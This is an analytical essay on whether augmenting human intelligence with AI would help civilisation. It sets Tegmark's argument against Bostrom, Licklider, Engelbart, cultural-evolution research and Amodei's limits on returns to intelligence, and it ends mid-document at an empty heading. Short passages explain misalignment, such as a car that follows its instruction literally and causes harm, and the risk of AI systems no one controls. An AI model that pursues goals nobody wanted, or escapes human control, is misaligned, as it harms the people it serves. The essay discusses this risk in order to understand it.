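# Augmenting Human Intelligence with AI: Whether It Benefits Civilisation, and Under What Conditions of Control

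## The claim, its origin and its terms

Intelligence augmentation is the use of technology to help people think, decide and solve problems better than they could unaided. Writing, the abacus and the spreadsheet all do this to some degree, and since the 1950s engineers and psychologists have wanted computers to do it too. In this century a number of physicists, philosophers and AI researchers have gone further and argued that, because civilisation came out of human intelligence, people who used artificial intelligence (AI) to amplify their own could build a far better civilisation than any so far, provided they keep the technology from harming them.

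Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, stated the claim most concisely. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of powerful technologies, and his statement opens its *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated web page for general readers. "Everything we love about civilization is a product of intelligence," he writes, so "amplifying our human intelligence with artificial intelligence" could help civilisation to "flourish like never before", "as long as we manage to keep the technology beneficial." In a 2017 interview, Massive's *Physicist Max Tegmark explains why AI will help humanity flourish*, he introduced the claim by saying that everything better about 2017 than the Stone Age was due to technology.

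### Where the wording comes from

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, expressed this idea before Tegmark in *Superintelligence* (2009), a three-page essay that shares its title with his later book. He wrote it after the website Edge asked its contributors what would change everything. Bostrom attributed humanity's position on Earth to the ingenuity of its brains, since its muscles and teeth are unremarkable. He observed that every invention, philosophical idea and scientific theory had to pass through a human mind first, and suggested that human brain power is "arguably" the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation.

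Tegmark's claim that civilisation is a product of intelligence is about where civilisation came from, whereas Bostrom's claim that intelligence is the rate-limiting factor is about what would happen if there were more of it. The first claim doesn't imply the second. Bread is a product of flour, but a bakery with plenty of flour and only one oven can't make more bread by adding flour. Bostrom's remark that all ideas pass through human minds supports the claim about origin, but it gives much less support to the claim about rate, which he hedged and did not try to prove.

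Five years later the idea appeared in *Stephen Hawking* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), an opinion piece published in The Independent on 1 May 2014. Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek used the science-fiction film *Transcendence* to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough. They wrote that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence". They said nobody could predict what people might achieve once AI tools magnified that intelligence, but the end of war, disease and poverty "would be high on anyone's list". Most of the article, however, is about danger. They warned that success in creating AI might be the biggest event in human history and also the last, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on how to avoid that.

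The Future of Life Institute used almost the same sentence in an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which was released on 11 January 2015 (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The letter's version promises less, since it omits war and describes the end of disease and poverty only as "not unfathomable". More than 11,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the co-founders of DeepMind. Their signatures are weak evidence for the claim about civilisation, however, because they were endorsing research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and the sentence about civilisation was included to explain why that research was worth doing. The companion article of the same title (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives examples of such research.

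Later versions of the claim drop the word "human". In 2014 and 2015 the claim called civilisation a product of *human* intelligence, but in Tegmark's 2017 interview and on the Future of Life Institute's web page it is a product of intelligence of any kind. The versions also differ on who would deliver the benefits. In The Independent, people with magnified intelligence might rid the world of war, disease and poverty. On the institute's page, a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, would do this by inventing the necessary technologies itself. A reader can share either hope without the other, and only the first is about augmenting people.

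### The argument in steps

Tegmark's sentence is short enough to leave a premise out. Written in full, the argument has four steps and a conclusion.

1. What people value in civilisation is a product of intelligence. *This fails if much of it came mainly from something else, such as cooperation, luck or inherited custom.*
2. More intelligence would bring more of what people value. *This fails if some other shortage now holds civilisation back, or if added intelligence does as much harm as good.*
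3. AI can amplify human intelligence. *This fails if AI does the thinking in people's place and leaves them no more capable than before.*
4. People keep the technology beneficial, or under control. *This fails if AI systems pursue ends that nobody wanted, or if the people who direct them turn them against others.*

So civilisation could flourish as never before.

The missing premise is step 2. Tegmark moves from the origin of civilisation to what more intelligence would do for it with only the word "so", and Bostrom's rate-limiting claim is the closest these texts come to connecting the two. Someone can therefore accept all of step 1 and still reject the argument.

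Tegmark says that amplified intelligence "has the potential" to help, which hardly anyone would deny. The argument becomes open to dispute when people use it as a reason to build or fund the technology, because the good outcome then has to be reasonably likely given the four steps.

Read literally, the condition in step 4, "as long as we manage to keep the technology beneficial", makes the argument close to circular, because a technology that stays beneficial will of course bring benefits. Replacing "beneficial" with "under control" makes the condition more informative. Control means that people can direct an AI system, correct it and stop it, which can be checked without first knowing how things turn out. But control doesn't guarantee benefit, since people can direct an obedient system towards a bad end. Tegmark recognises this. In Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, a podcast from Arizona State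 University, he said that intelligence is neither good nor evil, and that it would be bad news if "somebody or something" with goals unlike ours controlled the power that AI brings. His phrase covers two dangers: a person with bad aims and a machine that no person controls. The 2014 article had already separated them, arguing that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can.

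At the time of its web page, the Future of Life Institute proposed helping wisdom win a race against the growing power of technology. It wanted to do this by supporting safety research rather than by slowing the technology down. It has since changed its position and called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### What "intelligence" covers

Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. He chose a broad definition partly to avoid what he calls "carbon chauvinism", the assumption that only living things can be smart. In his interview with Massive, he added that no single number such as an IQ could measure intelligence, because it includes skills as different as multiplying, remembering, driving a car and showing empathy. Bostrom uses the term about as broadly, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom along with "book-smarts". The 2015 open letter describes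 intelligence somewhat more narrowly, as the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences.

A broad definition of intelligence makes step 1 much easier to accept. If intelligence includes every skill that helps people reach a difficult goal, then nearly everything people have made on purpose is a product of it. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark even defines a civilisation as an interacting group of intelligent life forms, which makes step 1 nearly true by definition. But researchers who study whether AI makes people more capable usually measure something quite specific, such as an exam score or the time it takes to write something. If someone uses the broad sense of intelligence to establish step 1 and a narrow one to establish step 3, the conclusion does not follow, because the two steps are about different things.

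Tegmark's definition also applies to groups, so a research institute or a parliament can be more or less intelligent than its members. Bostrom accordingly lists anonymous peer review, the patent system and the norm against personal attacks in scientific debate as ways of raising collective intelligence, along with better infant nutrition and drugs that improve memory. The definition doesn't specify what the goals are, so a swindler who learns to cheat more people has become more intelligent in Tegmark's sense.

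### Augmentation, enhancement and replacement

Step 3 depends on what it means to amplify somebody's intelligence. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) start with enhancement. They say a technology enhances people if it improves some aspect of their functioning beyond what counts as normal, or gives them a capability that people normally lack. A mere tool does neither. For example, a calculator helps its user multiply two long numbers correctly, but it doesn't improve the user's mathematical ability, because it does the reasoning for them.

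Many near-term uses of AI seem closer to using a calculator than to changing the user. Erler and Müller therefore propose a wider category, "intellectual augmentation", which covers improvements in decision-making and mental performance whether or not the person's own functioning changes. It includes enhancements, and the improvement can be direct or indirect. For example, the category covers both a brain-computer interface that stimulates the brain to sharpen attention and one that only alerts wearers when their minds wander.

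For step 3, that category is rather too wide. If any better result counts, a person who hands a problem to a machine and collects the answer has gained in intelligence, and the step is almost certain to hold. The phrase "amplifying human intelligence" suggests that there is still some human thinking to amplify. *Augmentation*, more strictly defined, is therefore using technology so that a person or group thinks, decides or solves problems better than they could without it, while the work remains theirs. *Enhancement* is augmentation that changes the person's own functioning rather than lending them a tool. *Replacement* means that the machine does the cognitive work and the person no longer needs to, or no longer can.

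### Licklider and Engelbart

The worry about where helping ends and replacing begins is as old as the proposal to think with computers. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider imagined a partnership so close that person and machine would think together in ways that no brain had managed alone. As part of his case, he tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, putting the results into comparable form took several hours of calculation, after which he saw what he wanted to know in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but his record makes it plausible that much intellectual work is clerical. He therefore proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge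 the results, while the machine does the routine work in between.

In some large control systems of Licklider's day, machines had already replaced most of the people, and the remaining operators did whatever had proved too hard to automate. He suggested calling these systems "humanly extended machines" and did not consider them partnerships.

He also did not expect the partnership to last forever. To avoid a quarrel with enthusiasts for AI, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he claimed only "a fairly long interim" for human-computer teams. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would be doing militarily significant thinking by themselves by about 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he allowed that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He promised humans even the role of setting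 goals only for "the early years". One of the founding texts of augmentation thus treats step 3 as a claim that may be true only for a period.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave the programme its name and a theory in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find a solution. His example is an architect who designs at a screen while the computer calculates and displays the results. The architect tries out a building on a hillside, moves it five feet, asks the machine for a view from the road above, and learns that one window will throw glare at drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

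Engelbart argued that augmentation raises the intelligence of the whole system, meaning a person together with the language, artifacts and methods they are trained to use, while the person's native intelligence stays the same. He thought it unlikely that anyone's intellectual effectiveness was "intelligence limited", because so much room remained for better tools and ways of working. His disagreement with Bostrom, who holds that brain power sets the pace of civilisation, is partly over words, since Bostrom counts notepads and spreadsheets as aids that boost "effective intelligence". But it is also practical. If Engelbart is right, a faster machine on its own will do less than its makers hope, and much of the gain has to come from people learning to work differently around it. He imagined a typewriter that could copy and rearrange old text at a stroke. Its owner would start to draft more freely,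 then find it worthwhile to keep elaborate files, and eventually adopt methods of work that were impractical with an ordinary typewriter.

### Four test cases

These definitions are useful only if they can classify actual devices. A calculator completely replaces its user if the task is to multiply two numbers. But multiplication is only a small part of designing a bridge. The engineer still chooses what loads to allow for and notices when a result is absurd, so the calculator augments her. Engelbart distinguished processes carried out entirely by the person, processes carried out entirely by the artifact, and composites of the two, which make up most real work. Whether a device augments or replaces its user therefore depends on which process we consider. For a child learning to multiply, multiplication is the whole task, so the calculator replaces the child.

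Satellite navigation is harder to classify. The driver chooses the destination and the device works out the route, which makes it a forerunner of the AI "advisers" that Erler and Müller discuss. It helps a courier deliver more parcels, and delivering them remains the courier's job. But an engineer who uses a calculator generally keeps a rough idea of what the answer should be, whereas a driver in a strange city may have nothing to check the instructions against. The device has taken over the task of finding the way, and if the driver's sense of direction fades through disuse, which experiments can test, the replacement becomes difficult to undo.

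This sort of replacement need not be a loss to the person. Erler and Müller describe a man, Theodore, who wants to invest his retirement savings well but has no wish to learn how. He can sensibly leave most of the decisions to a human or artificial adviser, and let his investment skills stay undeveloped while he does things he finds more rewarding. But Erler and Müller argue that people who relied on a machine's advice for every serious moral decision, and could defend those decisions only by repeating the machine's reasons, would have failed to develop an important part of themselves.

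A tutor that asks questions is easier to classify. Erler and Müller cite a proposal for a "Socratic" moral adviser that would prompt its users to work out sounder opinions instead of giving them verdicts. A mathematics tutor built the same way leaves the pupil to solve the equation. If the pupil can later solve similar equations without the tutor, the pupil has changed, and this is enhancement by the definition above. Erler and Müller reserve the word for functioning beyond the normal, which excludes a pupil who only reaches the ordinary standard for his age, but the looser sense is enough for step 3. This classification depends on the tutor withholding answers, because a tutor that gives them to impatient pupils is working as a calculator.

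The last device is a coding agent, a program that takes a request in ordinary language, then writes, tests and delivers the finished software. It augments an experienced programmer who settles the design, reads the code and could repair it, which is close to the division of labour that Licklider had in mind. A user who cannot program gets a working program, as a client does from hiring a software firm, but the programming itself is a case of replacement. The agent may still augment a larger task. If the user runs a clinic and wanted a better appointment book, she still runs the clinic. An experienced programmer may also come to approve whatever the agent proposes and deal only with the occasional thing it cannot do, becoming the human extension of a machine, much as Licklider described.

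Some philosophers would object to separating the user's reasoning from the device's. According to the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark helped to originate, an external device can be a literal part of someone's mind, so a calculator's reasoning would be its user's reasoning. Erler and Müller report Clark's conditions for this: the device must be reliably at hand, its information must be easy to access, and the user must accept that information more or less automatically. They also note that the thesis is controversial. It would offer little reassurance about the coding agent, because accepting the agent's output automatically is how a programmer stops being the author of the program, and the programmer might be unable to notice a mistake in the agent's reasoning even if it counted as their own in Clark's sense.

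So "AI augments people" is a definite claim only when the speaker names the task, the user, and what that user could still do or check alone. Civilisation can also benefit from AI without augmentation. Tegmark told Ask A Biologist about a friend with a supposedly incurable cancer, and said that the laws of physics permit a cure but people have not been clever enough to find it. A cure that a machine found unaided would benefit the friend just as much. But that benefit would not depend on step 3, and people might not be able to follow the system's work, so much more would depend on step 4.

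### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

Superintelligence is the extreme case of replacement. Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Designing AI is one of those domains, so such a machine could design a better successor, which could then design a better one still. The statistician I. J. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. Narrower systems already exceed people in single fields, such as chess, but are not superintelligent in this sense.

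Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want it to pursue. The Future of Life Institute illustrates a failure of alignment with a car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and arrives with a police helicopter overhead and a passenger covered in vomit. The car causes harm without malice, by following its instruction literally. Such failures become more dangerous as systems become more capable, because a more capable system is better at reaching whatever goal it has.

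An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The second part matters here because people could survive and still permanently lose the ability to decide their own future.

Bostrom wrote that ways of making people smarter, individually or collectively, "ought to be vigorously pursued", but he said that superintelligence could pose an existential risk. He called it an open question whether superintelligence would turn out for better or worse, and he thought the answer might depend on the goals its designers gave it at the start.

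## Intelligence as the source of what people value in civilisation

Step 1 of the argument is that what people value in civilisation is a product of intelligence. This can mean that civilisation could not have arisen without intelligence. It can also mean that differences in intelligence explain why some societies achieved more than others, or that intelligence alone was enough, so any sufficiently clever population would eventually have built a civilisation.

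Almost everyone accepts that intelligence was necessary for civilisation. The Future of Life Institute points out that people control tigers, which are stronger than they are, because people are smarter, and no other species has come close to building a city. But this gives Tegmark's argument very little support, because intelligence could have been necessary even if other things limited what people achieved. To get from step 1 to step 2, Tegmark needs evidence that achievement rose and fell with intelligence, or that intelligence needed little help from anything else.

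Most of the dispute is about those two stronger claims. The participants usually take "intelligence" to mean the reasoning power of individual people, which is narrower than Tegmark's definition of it as the ability to accomplish complex goals.

### The collective brain

The best-developed objection comes from Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics and Joseph Henrich of Harvard, who study cultural evolution. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), they reject the idea that a talented few invent things and everyone else receives them. They compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons. People copy one another, make mistakes and combine what they have copied, and over generations this produces tools that no single person could have designed or fully understands.

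On this account, new ideas have three main sources. The first is luck. Charles Goodyear accidentally touched rubber to a hot stove and noticed that it toughened instead of melting. The second is recombination, when one person combines ideas that had been separate. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same books by Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and travelling among islands. The third is gradual improvement. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit.

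Simultaneous discovery is hard to explain if progress depends on rare geniuses, because two of them would have to reach the same idea at nearly the same time. It is much less surprising if the ideas behind the discovery were already widely known. But a great many people had read Malthus, and very few of them found natural selection. Goodyear recognised the importance of what happened on the stove because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems. These cases suggest that exposure to the right ideas was necessary, but individual ability could still have mattered a great deal. Muthukrishna and Henrich also admit that they rely on chosen examples, since nobody has analysed a random set of innovations.

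Their explanation of why some societies innovate faster has a firmer structure. It builds on a mathematical model in Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Suppose that *N* people try to learn a craft, such as making nets, from the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most of them fall short of their teacher by a typical amount, α. But their results vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally a learner does better than the teacher through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies that learner. The average skill changes in each generation by

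Δz = −α + β(ε + ln *N*),

where ε is a constant of about 0.58 and ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is positive, the craft improves, and if it is negative, the craft decays.

The break-even population rises steeply with how hard the craft is to copy. If the typical shortfall is five times the spread, about 83 learners are enough to keep the craft going, but if it is seven times the spread, it takes about 616. A population that shrinks from 1,000 learners to 200 would therefore keep the easier craft and slowly lose the harder one, without any change in anyone's brain. Contact between groups has the same effect as a larger population, because *N* includes only people who can learn from one another. Faithful copying helps by reducing α, which is why teaching and writing matter so much.

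Individual cleverness matters in this theory. Muthukrishna and Henrich include better learning abilities among the things that make copying more faithful. They also think human culture was more likely to take off because our ancestors were already good at learning for themselves, which supports the claim that intelligence was necessary. In LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), a press release about the paper, Muthukrishna agreed that people's raw skills vary, but said for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart".

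Some of the evidence for this comes from a study of American patents and census records from 1880 to 1940, described in *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023). Counties with more people produced more patents per head, and the effect was larger where the population was more diverse, as measured by the variety of surnames. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in more diverse counties. This comparison holds family background roughly constant, although the more inventive members of a family may have been more likely to move to those counties.

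More contact does not always help. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that a very tightly connected population can settle on one solution too early and stop developing alternatives. Over a third of the cars made in the United States in 1900 were electric, but electric cars largely vanished for a century after Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range.

The collective-brain theory also makes it harder to explain a society's success by its citizens' test scores. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that societies make their members better at solving problems, through such things as schools and number systems, and they use this to explain why average IQ scores rose so much over time. If a society has both high scores and many inventions, its institutions may have produced both.

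### Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net.

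Some of this difference seems to have come from loss. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago and one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Henrich suggests that the Tasmanians also lost the ability to make warm clothing, which they had probably made with some of the bone tools. Fish bones disappear too, about 3,800 years ago, although he reports a rival view that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals and that the Tasmanians may never have fished.

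Henrich argues that isolation left the Tasmanians with fewer people to learn from, so they kept or improved their simpler skills and gradually lost the more complex ones. His explanation does not require them to have been less intelligent than their neighbours. If he is right, Tasmania is a strong counterexample to the claim that intelligence alone is enough, because capable people still lost useful technology.

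Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute nearly every part of this. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Long after abandoning them, the Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which are harder to make, although under the model the hardest skills should have suffered most.

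They also object that learners in small societies mostly copy their parents, whereas Henrich's learners seek out the best craftsman. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill when everyone copied a parent. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), reply that the original paper already covered this. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*, which slows change but leaves the break-even population the same unless *p* is zero. They cite evidence that foragers update what their parents taught them, such as Aka people who learn from great hunters.

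The comparative evidence is harder to settle. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of cultural complexity, and only two supported Henrich's prediction. Four of the others linked complexity only to environmental risk. Vaesen's co-author Mark Collard had himself reported favourable evidence with Ruttle and colleagues in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), which found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies counted the people in each group, whereas the theory concerns the number of people who share knowledge, possibly across several groups. That is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the theory difficult to refute until someone measures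 the contact between groups.

Laboratory results differ as well. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite three sets of experiments in which successive "generations" of participants built up more skill when they had more people to copy, provided the task was complex enough. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes, and the planes flew further over the generations when each participant had one predecessor to copy, but not when they had two or four, possibly because they had too much to remember. People working alone improved about as much as those with one predecessor. Paper planes may be too simple to test the theory, since one person can make good progress by trial and error, but the result shows that individual problem-solving can sometimes do as well as copying.

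Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian archaeology for a separate paper, saying that "little hinges on this single example". That seems right. Tasmania is poor evidence that isolation destroys complex skills, because the one clearly documented loss is of a simple tool. But critics of the Tasmanian case have not gone back to explaining differences between societies by intelligence. Vaesen and colleagues instead suggest population pressure, specialised trades and environmental risk, none of which refers to how clever anyone was. The studies did not measure individual intelligence, so they can't rule it out as a contributor, but they do show that researchers who disagree sharply about prehistoric technology can all explain it without citing intelligence.

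### Surroundings and technology

François Chollet, an AI researcher, reached a similar view by thinking about machines. His 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* attacks I. J. Good's idea of runaway self-improvement in machines. In the essay's summary, quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet describes the brain as "one piece in a broader system" that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, and that human intelligence lies largely in civilisation rather than in the brain.

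Chollet illustrates how far intelligence depends on its surroundings by imagining a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, where it might not survive for more than a few days. He also says that a scientist solves a problem by passing much of the work to computers, colleagues, paper notes and mathematical notation. So when we credit the scientist with the solution, we are partly crediting the people who invented the notation. Chollet adds that the environment, not the brain, is currently what limits human intelligence. If he is right, this is also a problem for step 2.

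Chollet mocked people who treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that this was "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee". He added that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to someone from 1517.

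Chimpanzees are a good counterexample to the more extreme version of Chollet's view. Families have raised them at home, in many of the same surroundings as human children, and none learned to hold a conversation. Civilisation may hold most of our intelligence, but using it requires a human brain. The comparison with 1517, however, supports Chollet. People in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, so the difference in what they could do must have come from five centuries of accumulated knowledge, tools and organisation.

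Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point about history central to their view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not a new kind of being. They prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate and their ancestors could not. Most of this added power comes from knowledge and technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to increase human power in the same way.

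Tegmark could reply that people owe their power to technology, but owe their technology to intelligence. People did have to think in order to invent things, but that doesn't mean raw intelligence explains why their power grew. If brains stayed roughly the same while power grew enormously, the growth must have come from something that did vary, such as how much people knew, how many of them were working on a problem and what equipment they had. This is compatible with thinking that AI will help a great deal, but the reason would be that AI is another powerful tool.

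### Products of intelligence that people do not value

Even if intelligence produced everything people love about civilisation, it also produced much that they hate. Nerve gas took skilled chemists, and a secret police force must be well organised to keep files on millions of citizens. The Future of Life Institute's own page gives the example of autonomous weapons, AI systems that people program to kill. More intelligence could bring more hospitals and more nerve gas, and what people get depends on their motives as well as their abilities.

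Another objection is that some things people value are not products of intelligence. Parents loved their children long before there were cities, and rainforests grew without human design. A defender can reply that Tegmark meant only what we love "about civilization", which excludes wild nature and perhaps most human affection. But then step 1 covers only part of what makes life good, and more of that part may mean less of the rest. The institute warns that a superintelligence might treat people as people treat ants when a hydroelectric project floods an anthill. The same project might flood a valley loved by the people who wanted the electricity. Intelligence can also protect things it did not make. Vaccines keep alive children whose parents would have loved them anyway, and running a nature reserve takes skill. The objection therefore limits what step 1 can claim, but it does not show that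 intelligence is bad for everything step 1 leaves out.

### The price of a broad definition

Defenders of step 1 have a good reply to the collective-brain objection. Tegmark's definition of intelligence covers groups, so there is no reason to exclude the tools that groups use, and a community that keeps a difficult craft alive counts as intelligent too. Henrich and Muthukrishna come close to agreeing when they write that cultural evolution can "turn mindless mobs into wise crowds" through political, legal and scientific institutions. Chollet's civilisation and Narayanan and Kapoor's technology then count as parts of human intelligence, and it no longer matters much that individual brains did so little by themselves. Only luck falls outside any definition of intelligence, as when mould drifted in through an open window and killed Alexander Fleming's bacteria, though Fleming's noticing what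 had happened does count as intelligence.

This reply saves step 1, but one of its drawbacks is that intelligence can no longer explain why some societies achieved more than others. If a society's intelligence includes everything that helps it reach complex goals, then saying it achieved more because it was more intelligent only means that it achieved more because it was better at achieving things. Explaining the difference would still require looking at specific factors, such as population, schooling, trade and law.

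The broad definition creates a larger problem for the word "amplifying". If intelligence belongs to groups and institutions as well as individuals, then amplifying it includes improving those groups and institutions. Muthukrishna and Henrich discuss several ways of doing this that have nothing to do with AI. They suggest that patent laws are often too strong, because they stop ideas from flowing between people, though they think abolishing patents might also reduce innovation. They also cite studies in which food stamps in the United States, unemployment insurance in France and more forgiving bankruptcy laws led more people to start businesses. They attribute this to the safety net, which lets people risk failure and build ties with strangers instead of relying on their families. On the broad definition, a government that introduces food stamps may therefore be amplifying human intelligence,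 although starting a business is only a rough measure of innovation, and Muthukrishna and Henrich warn that the taxes needed to pay for such schemes may discourage innovation.

Suppose an AI assistant makes every scientist in a field a better reasoner, and the scientists then consult it instead of one another. In Henrich's model, each of them might copy existing skills more faithfully, which reduces α. But *N* falls if they have fewer colleagues to learn from, and β, the variety on which improvement depends, falls if they all adopt the assistant's suggestions. The field could become less intelligent even as each member became more intelligent, and an experiment on one person working with one assistant would not detect the loss.

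## The returns to additional intelligence

Step 2 of the argument is that more intelligence would bring more of what people value. This step fails if something other than intelligence now limits civilisation, as the single oven limits the bakery that has plenty of flour.

In economics, the marginal return to an input is what one more unit of it adds when everything else stays fixed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what AI might achieve if all goes well. In his example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He thinks people should ask how much greater intelligence helps with each task, and how soon.

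Amodei describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. It would replace researchers more than augment them, but the question about returns is the same wherever the intelligence comes from. He rejects both the view that such an AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. His company sells AI, which gives him an interest in finding high returns, so the limits he concedes carry more weight than they would coming from a sceptic.

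### Five limits

The speed of the outside world limits what additional intelligence can achieve. Biologists must wait for cells to divide and animals to age, and they must often run experiments in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. A cure for cancer may therefore take some minimum time that more intelligence cannot shorten. Another limit is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

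Some things are also too complex to predict. Amodei's example is three bodies moving under one another's gravity, a chaotic system in which small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

Other limits come from people, including the legal requirements on clinical trials, the habits of patients and the behaviour of governments. Amodei believes that regulation or misplaced fear greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both technologies worked. Finally, the laws of physics set limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which restricts how densely anyone can pack computation.

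All of these limits except physical law can loosen with time. Smarter biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and smarter officials might design faster trials. Amodei expects such limits to severely restrict what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects intelligence to provide ways around more and more of them later.

### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how much these limits matter. Suppose that a share *s* of the time a task takes is thinking, and the rest, 1 − *s*, is everything else, such as waiting for cells to grow. If thinking becomes *k* times faster, it takes *s*/*k* of the original time, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole task therefore speeds up by a factor of

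1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a task is half thinking and half waiting, and the thinking becomes ten times faster, the task takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original time, a speedup of about 1.8 times. However fast the thinking becomes, the speedup can't exceed 2 times, because the waiting still takes half the original time.

| Share of the task that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
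|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

The gain also depends on which part of the work gets faster. Licklider recorded his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparation. A machine that made the preparation instant would have let him work about 6.7 times as fast. One that made only the other 15 per cent ten times faster would have let him work about 1.16 times as fast.

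The formula is too pessimistic in two respects. It treats the time spent on everything else as fixed, but better thinking may show that some of the experiments are unnecessary. It also measures only how long one task takes, although many tasks can run at once, such as growing cells in ten thousand laboratories. More copies of an AI can run more experiments side by side, but the work still needs several rounds, one after another. This is why Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

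Amodei's main estimate is more modest. He guesses that powerful AI could increase the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. If AI made thinking 100 times faster and the whole gain came from finishing each project sooner, thinking would have to account for about 91 per cent of current project time. His estimate requires a smaller share because he also counts on running many projects in parallel.

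He gives three reasons for expecting high returns in biology. A tiny number of researchers make most of the big discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began as small ones that looked unpromising, so money does not seem to have been the main shortage.

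These reasons are suggestive, but each can be explained another way. Early success brings a scientist funding, students and equipment, which make a second success more likely. Biologists noticed the odd DNA sequences now called CRISPR in the 1980s without knowing what they were for, and it took an experiment, published in 2007, to show that they protect bacteria against viruses. Amodei also says that the scientific community often delays discoveries for years by failing to support promising work, and cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines. This is evidence against his view, because the inventor already had the idea and lacked backing.

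Amodei expects less from AI outside biology. He is not as confident that it can reduce poverty, because economies involve so many human constraints. He also sees "no strong reason" to believe it would favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides of a conflict. Hawking and his co-authors had hoped for an end to war, disease and poverty alike, but on Amodei's account added intelligence would help most with disease, less certainly with poverty, and perhaps not at all with war.

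### Ten million scientists

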